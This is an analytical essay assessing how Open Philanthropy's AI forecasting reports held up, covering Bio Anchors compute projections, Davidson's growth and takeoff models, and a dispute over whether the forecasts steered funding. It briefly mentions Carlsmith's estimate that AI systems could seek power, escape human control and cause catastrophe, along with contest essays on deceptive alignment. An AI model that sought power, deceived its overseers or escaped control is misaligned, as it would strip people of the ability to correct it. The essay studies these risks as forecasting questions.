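# How Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations reports on AI have held up

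## The reports, their purpose and their influence on grantmaking

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded work on malaria, farm animal welfare and the risk of a catastrophe from AI, among other causes. Between 2020 and 2023 its Worldview Investigations team, a small group of researchers, published long reports on when very capable AI might arrive, how fast it might change the economy and whether people could keep control of it. The main authors, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, have since left.

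A funder with such a spread of causes can use forecasts of this kind to choose between them. If transformative AI is a century away, malaria nets probably do more good than AI safety research, but if it is fifteen years away, the research may do more good. The timeline also affects the choice between kinds of AI research. Outsiders cared about the forecasts because of how much money was involved. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander put the organisation's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety.

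The reports did not set an official forecast for Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he saw Cotra's report as a tool for informing views on timing, not a complete forecast.

### Terms

Cotra forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which she defines as software whose full use would speed world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. She took the factor of ten from the Industrial Revolution, when growth went from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, and at 20% it would more than double in four years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. AGI could exist for some time before it had such an effect on growth, so a forecast of one is not automatically a forecast of the other.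 Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, and takeoff as the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to 100%.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a training run's total FLOP measures its size. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run with ten times the FLOP of an earlier one, on algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

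### The forecasts and their review

Cotra's Bio Anchors report uses the brain and other biological benchmarks to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra revised the forecast in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Davidson wrote one report on what the history of AI research alone implies about when AGI will arrive, another on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and a later one on the speed of takeoff. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe.

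| Report | Author | Date | Question | Headline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Cotra | September 2020 | When will transformative AI arrive? | Median of 2050 |
| Update to Bio Anchors | Cotra | August 2022 | The same | Median of 2040 |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson | March 2021 | How likely is AGI by 2100, judging from little more than the history of research? | About 20% |
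| Power-seeking AI | Carlsmith | April 2021 | How likely is an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070? | About 5% |
| Explosive growth | Davidson | June 2021 | How likely is AI to drive explosive growth this century? | At least 10% |
| Takeoff speeds | Davidson | January 2023 | How long will takeoff last? | Median of about 3 years |

A single number does not summarize the team's forecasts well. Cotra's median was 2050, but she also gave a roughly 15% chance by 2036, which matters for the dispute below. Estimates also varied widely within the team. Cotra put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at about 80%, and six months later Davidson, starting from much less information, put it at about 20%.

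Before publication, the authors sent drafts to invited experts, and the organisation often published the experts' comments beside the author's replies. Carlsmith's reviewers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought the danger far greater than Carlsmith did. Reviewers of the takeoff report answered set questions. In one completed form, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer lists the sections they read and restates Davidson's approach, which helps Davidson tell a real objection from a misreading. This reviewer had studied the summaries, the mathematical description and the evidence on how much extra training computation takeoff would span, but had only skimmed the rest. Some pages of the published reports may therefore not have had close outside scrutiny. Readers could check some of the work themselves with Epoch AI's *An Interactive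 Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a web version of Davidson's model with a full mathematical description.

### Three tests

The sections that follow put the same questions to each report.

- Did the inputs match what people later measured? Several of the forecasts depend on quantities such as spending on the largest training runs or the pace of algorithmic progress. Checking these takes no view about the far future, so it gives the firmest verdicts.
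- Does the conclusion still look plausible? Nobody can yet score a 5% risk by 2070. What one can ask is whether well-informed people, the author included, would still write the same number. This is softer evidence, because forecasters read one another and react to the same news.
- Did reviewers catch the faults in advance? Here hindsight is a hazard. If ten reviewers object in both directions, somebody will turn out to have been right, so credit should go to objections that named the actual fault and not merely the direction of the error.

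A report can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, its forecast can be accurate because errors in the inputs cancel out, or wrong because it left out an important factor, even if every input was correct.

### Did the forecasts control the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it had held bad timelines and bad estimates of risk. He said that these beliefs controlled funding and that the organisation promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He cited Bio Anchors and Carlsmith's report, with its 5% risk estimate. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view and that MIRI should expect funding decisions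 to rest on roughly those premises.

He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had power over substantial funding, or that the organisation had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that the organisation tolerated dissent in internal discussion would not count.

The replies partly support his account of what the organisation believed. In the LessWrong copy of the discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and who claimed some inside knowledge, agreed that a median of about thirty years and a risk of about 10% were fair summaries of its views around 2020. The person who oversaw the organisation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 said that their personal view in November 2021, and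 for several years before, was a chance of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. Those dates are, if anything, later than Cotra's. They now put the chance above 50% by about 2031.

Other evidence suggests that some staff were more worried. One commenter recalled thinking Carlsmith's low estimate "silly at the time" and believed that most people working on AI risk grants put the danger higher. There is also a record from the period. In a 2021 survey, four Open Philanthropy staff gave probabilities of 50%, 50%, 35% and 6% that AI systems acting against their deployers' intentions would drastically reduce the value of the future. Four people are not a representative sample, but their answers show that some staff held views well above Carlsmith's.

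Yudkowsky's charge is weaker where it concerns "Oxford" effective altruists. Replying to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord cited a 2017 exercise in which staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. William MacAskill added that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. The Oxford forecasts are evidence against the claim about beliefs but not the claim about money, because the Oxford staff did not control Open Philanthropy's budget.

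In the most substantial reply about funding in the LessWrong thread, a commenter argued that a funder's median forecast need not drive its grants. The commenter had the impression that most of the organisation's AI safety funding targeted scenarios with timelines shorter than thirty years and risks above 10%, because staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI has a 15% chance of arriving early, and a grant does ten times as much good if it does. The early scenario then contributes 1.5 units of expected value and the late one 0.85, so nearly two-thirds of the grant's expected value comes from an outcome the funder thinks unlikely.

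In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%, and that this belief was important to ranking the cause as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. The former head of its AI risk work described spending significant time on what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained, and argued that making good predictions is different from making good decisions. On this account, many people with the shortest timelines had better dates but wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, which would have been a worse allocation.

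This seems to me the strongest answer to Yudkowsky's claim about control, though it does not dispose of his worry. He replied that a funder who tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably survivable will get papers that fit that outlook, whatever scenario the grant is nominally for. The researcher from the funded centre, by contrast, remembered an Open Philanthropy employee declining to state a view so that grantees would not shape their own to match, but one anecdote cannot settle how hundreds of applicants behaved. Another commenter pointed to a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's own write-up said that anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million had been defensible, and that it chose the bottom of the range for signalling reasons. This is good evidence that reputation affected a grant, but not that Cotra's median did.

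Grant records can show who received money, when, how much and for what stated purpose. They do not show a grantmaker's probabilities, the proposals that the organisation turned down or those that people never wrote because they expected a refusal. They can also mislead a careful reader. One commenter searched the organisation's AI grants for a set of commissioned forecasts, found nothing and concluded that it had probably not paid for them. The person who had commissioned them replied that it had, probably by paying the forecasting company directly. Staff statements fill some of these gaps, but most of those in the thread are memories written years later in answer to an accusation. The 2016 post deserves more weight than any of them, though internal memos and a list of rejected applications would deserve more still.

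### Did the organisation promote them?

Publishing a report lends it the publisher's reputation, whatever the publisher intends. Owen Cotton-Barratt told Yudkowsky that he had read the reports as earnest attempts to find the truth and to let others argue with the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the attempts were earnest but said this did not excuse the result.

A better defence would need to show that the organisation also published views on the other side before ChatGPT. The obvious candidate is Davidson's takeoff work, which implied considerably shorter timelines than Bio Anchors, but the report came out in January 2023, after ChatGPT, and unpublished work could not have promoted that view earlier. A commenter who had worked on the engineering of the model confirmed in the LessWrong thread that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent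 a year on features, feedback and robustness checks, and an all but final report was ready well before ChatGPT's release, according to the same commenter. This answers the suspicion that the organisation produced or released the analysis only once short timelines had become respectable.

Two statements from August 2022 come closer to what Yudkowsky asked for. Cotra published her update, with a median of 2040, eighteen years away. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Yudkowsky did not find Karnofsky's statement helpful and compared it to measured remarks from an expert on a sinking ship. But by Yudkowsky's own stated threshold, it looks like at least a partial counterexample, because a co-chief executive was calling estimates below 10% overconfident three months before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that both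 statements were personal posts, which carried far less institutional weight than a flagship report.

One participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, because they feared it would draw others into building AI. If that was common, the organisation's grants were probably better than its public forecasts suggested, and the public had a less alarming picture than insiders did.

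### The AI worldviews contest

According to *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in a contest meant to find new considerations that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk. Yudkowsky's claim that was easiest to check was that all the money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk.

The list of winners supports him, since one entry argued for later arrival of AGI, five argued for less danger, and none argued for earlier arrival or more danger. The two first prizes went to *AGI and the EMH*, in which Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish took low real interest rates as evidence against AGI within thirty years, and to Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which disputes an argument that AI systems will suddenly outgrow their training. David Wheaton won a second prize for *Deceptive Alignment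 is <1% Likely by Default*, and Zach Freitas-Groff won another for a paper that drew starting odds of an AI catastrophe from historical comparisons. Third prizes went to Michael Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and to Alex Bates's *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, which argued that a fuller treatment of uncertainty makes low-risk worlds more likely.

It is less clear what the pattern proves. Open Philanthropy wrote in its announcement that other judges might reasonably have picked other winners, that an entry could be useful without being wholly persuasive, and that the choices did not represent its settled tastes. Such disclaimers are easy to make, but the judges could choose only from what people sent in, and without the losing entries one cannot tell whether the panel was biased or the pool was lopsided. The contest also took place in 2023, after Yudkowsky's own cut-off,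 so it is weak evidence about what controlled grants in 2020.

Yudkowsky went further in the LessWrong thread and suggested that superforecasters, people chosen for their strong measured record on short-range questions, had sensed which way the funder wanted them to disagree with it. His example was a 1% forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter who took this to come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 found that the superforecasters there had given at least 5%. Open Philanthropy says that it gave no funding specifically for that tournament, but it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research two months after the tournament ended. The superforecasters also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Bio Anchors had projected nearly thirty times as much, $1 billion, for 2025.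 That gap is evidence against their trying to please the funder by agreeing with it, but Yudkowsky's theory was that the funder secretly wanted them to disagree in that direction. He allowed that they might simply have made an honest and terrible forecast.

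## Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast and its 2022 update

### The method

Bio Anchors estimated, for each year after 2020, the probability that developers could by then afford the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. In 2021, Cotra told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that the date when this training becomes affordable is only a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. It might arrive earlier, if several specialised models transformed the economy before any single model could, or later, if developers had enough computing power but lacked the data.

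Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate for Open Philanthropy that the human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, based on each synapse firing about once a second and each firing being worth one to ten FLOP. Her median guess was that a transformative model would need ten times that. The model could do without some human abilities, which might reduce the requirement by a factor of ten, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolution's.

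Six comparisons, or anchors, then led from the brain to the cost of training:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Three neural-network anchors (short, medium and long horizon) take a model ten times the size of the brain and extrapolate from the cost of training smaller ones. They run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.
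- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the human genome has bytes. Training then has to find something like a baby's rules for learning, which is a smaller target than an adult's knowledge.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons, over a billion years ago. It is the most demanding of the six.

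The neural-network anchors cover such a wide range because nobody knew how long a model would have to act before getting feedback on its performance. Cotra called this time the effective horizon length. A language model guesses the next word and gets feedback at once, while a model playing a ten-minute game of StarCraft gets one data point at the end. On the short-horizon anchor, a typical data point takes about 32 seconds of the model's running time, and Cotra's median requirement was about 22 trillion data points. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the total is 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the bottom of the range. If each data point took a year, the total would be about a million times larger.

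Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors was the most subjective part of the forecast. She marked down the lifetime anchor because models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task, and the genome anchor because attempts to train models in that way had not worked well. She also discounted any estimate that implied training was already very cheap, because if a million dollars were enough, somebody would have done it. People with short timelines complained that this came close to ruling out their view in advance. Weighting the anchors equally gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most. She also allowed a 10% chance, falling to 3% by 2100, that none of the anchors would be enough.

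On the supply side, Cotra projected that spending on a single training run would rise from about $1 billion to 1% of GDP, roughly a trillion dollars, by 2050. Hardware had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she guessed that it would improve by six more over the next 80. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required about every two and a half years until they reached a ceiling, though she said she had basically nothing to go on in choosing the ceilings.

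A simplified example shows how much the growth rates matter. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches that level in about 22 years, or 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gets there in about 12 years, or 2032. Cotra used a range of requirements spread over some 22 orders of magnitude instead of a single figure. She also assumed that growth would slow over time, which is probably part of the reason her median was 2050 rather than the early 2040s.

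### Forecast growth and measured growth

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander scored the inputs against Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. He used a comparison that John Crox had made for Davidson's takeoff model. The table's forecasts for physical computation are the total divided by algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | Cotra | Davidson | Measured |
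|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training computation | 2.8-fold | about 2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | about 1.25-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | about 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives the same total, 3.6, for Davidson, but the default settings of Davidson's model produce about 2.5. Developers' physical computation alone grew as fast as Cotra had expected from computation and algorithmic progress combined.

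Alexander found both forecasters close on spending and hardware prices, and was impressed that they had more or less foreseen the data centre boom. Neither allowed for training runs getting longer. It is fair to call their estimates close for a single year, but the errors compound. Over five years, Cotra's rates underestimate growth in physical computation by a factor of about 4 and algorithmic progress by a factor of about 65. In the simplified case above, correcting only algorithmic progress cuts the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only physical computation cuts it to 18. Alexander also says the corrected rates moved Davidson's model to 2030, but in Crox's rerun they brought the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the estimate of how much computation AGI needs.

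Newer data fit the growth rate for physical computing. Epoch AI reported in June 2026, on its *AI scaling* page, that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This figure measures installed capacity rather than the size of a training run, and it can't be used to check algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure.

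Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress went wrong in two steps. She warned readers she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) this took. The 2019 classifier needed 1/44 as many FLOP as AlexNet. Across the six models, the requirement halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

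Cotra then slowed this rate to 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers could optimize directly for an image benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model, which might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Katja Grace's older survey of six fields also seemed to show a similar or slightly slower pace. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the shortfall came from the Hernandez and Brown figure and 30% from Cotra's adjustment.

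Alexander attributes the larger part to the choice of task. Matching a 2012 score was no longer difficult, and researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while there was still plenty to find at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown's own results hinted at this, since they also found faster gains for some transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3.

### The price of a training run

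Training spending allows a fairer comparison between Cotra and other forecasters, because superforecasters answered nearly the same question in 2022. Cotra forecast $1 billion for 2025, and the superforecasters forecast $35 million for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. If that is near the top of the range, Cotra's forecast was 2.5 times too high. Spending was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the matching figure for 2024 is $160 million, more than four times the superforecasters' forecast. They were further off than Cotra even though they had two more years of data.

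These ratios are only a rough comparison. Cotra told Filan that her spending figures assumed developers believed they had a good chance of building something close to transformative AI, so the figures were not unconditional forecasts of company spending. The price of one training run also leaves out failed attempts and experiments. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in total in 2024.

### The critics

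In his 2021 critique, as Scott Alexander recounts it on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the whole calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of 1900's engineering could have built the aircraft of 1920. If deep learning would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find something else first. Alexander gives him credit for the conclusion, since dates before 2050 now look much more likely. But in Alexander's view the new approach has not appeared and deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected, so Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about why the forecast was too late.

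That verdict depends on how one counts reasoning models, which since 2024 have worked through problems at length before answering and so use more computation per question. Alexander sees a kink in the trend but no new paradigm. A critic on LessWrong replied that reasoning models were exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had been talking about. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had jumped a hundredfold, which would mean that much of the gain came from something other than the training computation Cotra was projecting. A commenter answered that the extra thinking had produced about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it soon costs more than hiring a person.

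Alexander has the better argument about the word "paradigm", because reasoning models are the same kind of network with further training. The critic still has a point about measurement, because if ability can rise this much with so little extra training computation, a forecast based on training computation will tend to give dates that are too late unless its estimate of algorithmic progress happens to be high enough to cover the difference.

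Alexander and the critic also disagree about the anchors. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for over 90% of the evolution anchor. The critic thinks a method that lets them influence the date of AGI is no longer grounded in its subject, and that the extremes cancelling doesn't restore trust in it. This is a good reason to distrust the spread of Cotra's estimates, but a weaker reason to distrust the median, which hardly depends on the nematodes.

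Alexander's argument is weaker when he uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to rule out the shortest horizon. METR measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training. A model trained on quick feedback may be able to complete long tasks, so success at hour-long tasks does not show that training required waiting an hour for feedback.

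The blogger nostalgebraist identified the weak input in Bio Anchors, its forecast of algorithmic progress, but did not say which way it was wrong. The main complaint was that the report was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue. Relying on that assumption has not mattered much so far. Almost as an aside, nostalgebraist added that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model.

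Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving time of computing prices and the rate of algorithmic progress, rather than distributions that could change over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bio Anchors gave a probability of under 10% to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Wider distributions would have raised that figure but would not have corrected the central estimate of algorithmic progress, which was too low.

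Cotra had tested some of the inputs herself. She told Filan that the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10% if developers were already willing to spend $100 billion instead of $1 billion. The chance by 2036 rose from 20% to 25% if spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half years. She ranked the brain's computing power first in importance and the horizon length second. She called algorithmic progress probably the worst of her estimates outside the anchors, but did not expect it to determine the result.

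One forecaster later recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a preferred value at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked why anyone should trust a method that could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suspected that the forecaster's intuition about the date had come first. The forecaster said that playing with the model had changed that intuition. Either way, with different inputs, the same model could have produced today's dates back in 2020.

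### The 2022 update

Besides moving the median to 2040, Cotra's 2022 update put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 15% and raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this second change meant that what she had seen and thought through since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timelines was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because that would speed up all later progress. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one. The full feedback loop is still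 a forecast, but Cotra and others now centre their timelines on the automation of AI research.

Her second reason has held up best. She had believed that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would take long data points that each required a lot of compute. By 2022 she thought that coding models with quick feedback and plenty of data could transform AI research without that ability, and she gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models would be enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI agents completing what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. These agents were trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, which Cotra had allowed for.

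She was also right to expect investors to put in more as AI products earned more, which the update allowed for. The original had extrapolated spending and research from simple trends. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached an annual rate of $30.5 billion in December 2025. Deep learning also kept scaling, and her decision to update when models beat forecasts on tests of mathematics and general knowledge looks sound. Another reason for her update was that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. That difference equals a little under two years of growth at 3.6-fold a year.

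Cotra's 2022 update did not list a new starting rate for algorithmic progress. A commenter asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. She did expect research to speed up with investment, so the update took some account of the problem. But she took ten years off her median mostly for other reasons and left the biggest error in the original forecast largely uncorrected.

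Two considerations had pushed her toward later dates. First, she was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, and took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed or harder to turn into products. ChatGPT came out three months after her update. Second, DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that a model of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed. Commenters found it odd that a way to reach the same performance with less compute could delay AI. It does so only if one fixes the model's size in advance by comparison with the brain, which is a fair example of how the anchors could mislead.

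In Cotra's updated forecast, the probability of transformative AI rose by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year over the next decade, because she thought the spending boom could not last without producing it. She acknowledged that she had an incentive to change her forecast too little, since a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

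### Forecasts in 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, has since made forecasts that readers can check within months. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She also expected AI to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, when the record was just under five hours. Looking back at her predictions for 2025, she found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark score and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion.

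The software forecast held up for less than two months. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that over 100 hours by December was a better guess. As in 2020, she had relied on a past rate of improvement, and the rate had gone up. She kept her 10% probability for automated AI research. Other forecasters had told her it was too high, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out.

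Cotra noted in a later Planned Obsolescence post that, with dates this close, changing the definition can double or triple a forecaster's median. She defined parity in AI research there as the point at which losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the people. Redwood Research gives her median as early 2030 for this milestone and mid-2032 for parity in production, which covers chips, factories and power stations. Neither is the same as a tenfold rise in economic growth, but production parity is closer to it, and her median for production parity is about eight years earlier than the median in her 2022 update.

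Her other statements fit those dates. She told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any remote work in the early 2030s. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she said that AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, put the chance of that within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, because he thought practical barriers make work in the physical world much slower than work on software.

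## Davidson's reports on timing, economic growth and takeoff

### Forecasting AGI from how long people have tried

Cotra's forecast depends on estimates of the brain's computation, computing prices and algorithmic progress. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew almost none of this, only that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not succeeded.

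Davidson's rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in (N + n). If N is 300, the chance for 2021, after 64 failed years, is 1 in 364. The chance of reaching the end of 2036 without AGI is then 363/379, or about 96%, which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by then. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic version of this calculation, sets N at 2. This gives 20% by 2036, but assumes even odds of success in the first year of research.

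Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35% for 2100. They are higher than the simple calculation's results because he also gave weight to versions that count trials by researcher-years or computation instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so each calendar year contained more trials.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's method, called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson's report has a partial answer. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps instead, the yearly chances after a few decades were within a factor of two of his original estimates. But this does not explain how to choose the first-trial probability, which matters more than any other input. Davidson based his figure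 of 1 in 300 on loose comparisons with other ambitious technologies, and he called all of those arguments fairly weak.

Davidson's method excludes evidence about how close AI is to the goal, so it would be unfair to blame it for missing the success of large language models. He listed this exclusion as a weakness and thought it made his near-term figures too high, but it now probably makes them too low. It is fairer to criticize his projections of researcher numbers and computation, because those were inputs.

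### Could AI make the economy grow ten times faster?

Davidson's next report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), checked whether economics gave a reason to dismiss Cotra's forecast. Past growth and economists' expectations both seem to give one. Income per head in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In a survey of economists, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100, although nobody had prompted them to think about advanced AI.

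Over the longer record, however, world growth has accelerated. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. A curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to 12,000 years of data reaches infinite output in 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, the curve should not be extrapolated literally.

Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a summary for general readers, attributes the past acceleration in economic growth to a feedback loop. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, which fed still more people. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. New ideas then raised incomes instead of the population, and growth levelled off. AI that could replace workers in research and production would restore the loop, because the wealth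 from its ideas would pay for more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

The production half of the argument doesn't depend on ancient history. Extra laptops raise output while there are workers who need them, but add little after that. If AI can also do the work, a firm can build workers as well as laptops, and that limit goes away. Economists describe this in terms of returns to the inputs that people can accumulate. If doubling all of these inputs doubles output, returns are constant and growth is steady, but if it more than doubles output, returns are increasing and growth speeds up.

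Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He multiplied a chance above 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough by a chance above one in three that it then causes explosive growth. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so. His estimate for the arrival of human-level AI looks low today. Raising it to 90% and leaving the other estimate alone would put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what human-level AI would do to the economy.

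Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, thought 30% annual growth very unlikely. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* he pointed out that 25 years of it would make people about 1,000 times richer, whereas all of history has brought Americans to about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation. His main objection was bottlenecks. One farmer with a combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, so corn is cheap and farming has shrunk from half of American output to a couple of per cent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million more of them would not get anybody across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too, since an AI physicist that needs a larger particle collider to test a theory has to wait for people to build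 one.

Davidson replied to Jones that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds. He also described a route to much faster growth that needs little new infrastructure. Some people already consume $1 million a year, about 100 times the world average, and raising everyone to that level in 18 years would take growth of 30% a year. AI systems could supply much of this consumption as expert medical advice, teaching, legal work and real-time guidance for people in manual jobs. The argument is persuasive for services that consist mostly of expertise, but less so for the houses, land and other people's time that make up the rest of such a person's spending.

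Dietrich Vollrath, another growth economist, gave the most sceptical numbers. He put the chance of explosive growth in output near 0%, and in productivity at perhaps 20%, even if AI could replace people in every task. He gave two reasons for the difference. First, people whose pay doubles every seven years might retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, so that output stays flat while productivity rises rapidly. Second, as some products become very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so overall growth moves towards the rate of whatever improves most slowly, such as massages or restaurant meals.

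Davidson answered that average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so raising it to the American level would multiply output sixfold before demand was satiated. Vollrath accepted this as a good counter-argument and conceded that satiation might be 100 years away. He also agreed that people may always want better health, which would give them a reason to keep building AI researchers. He did not accept Davidson's appeal to billionaires, pointing out that Jeff Bezos does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as other people.

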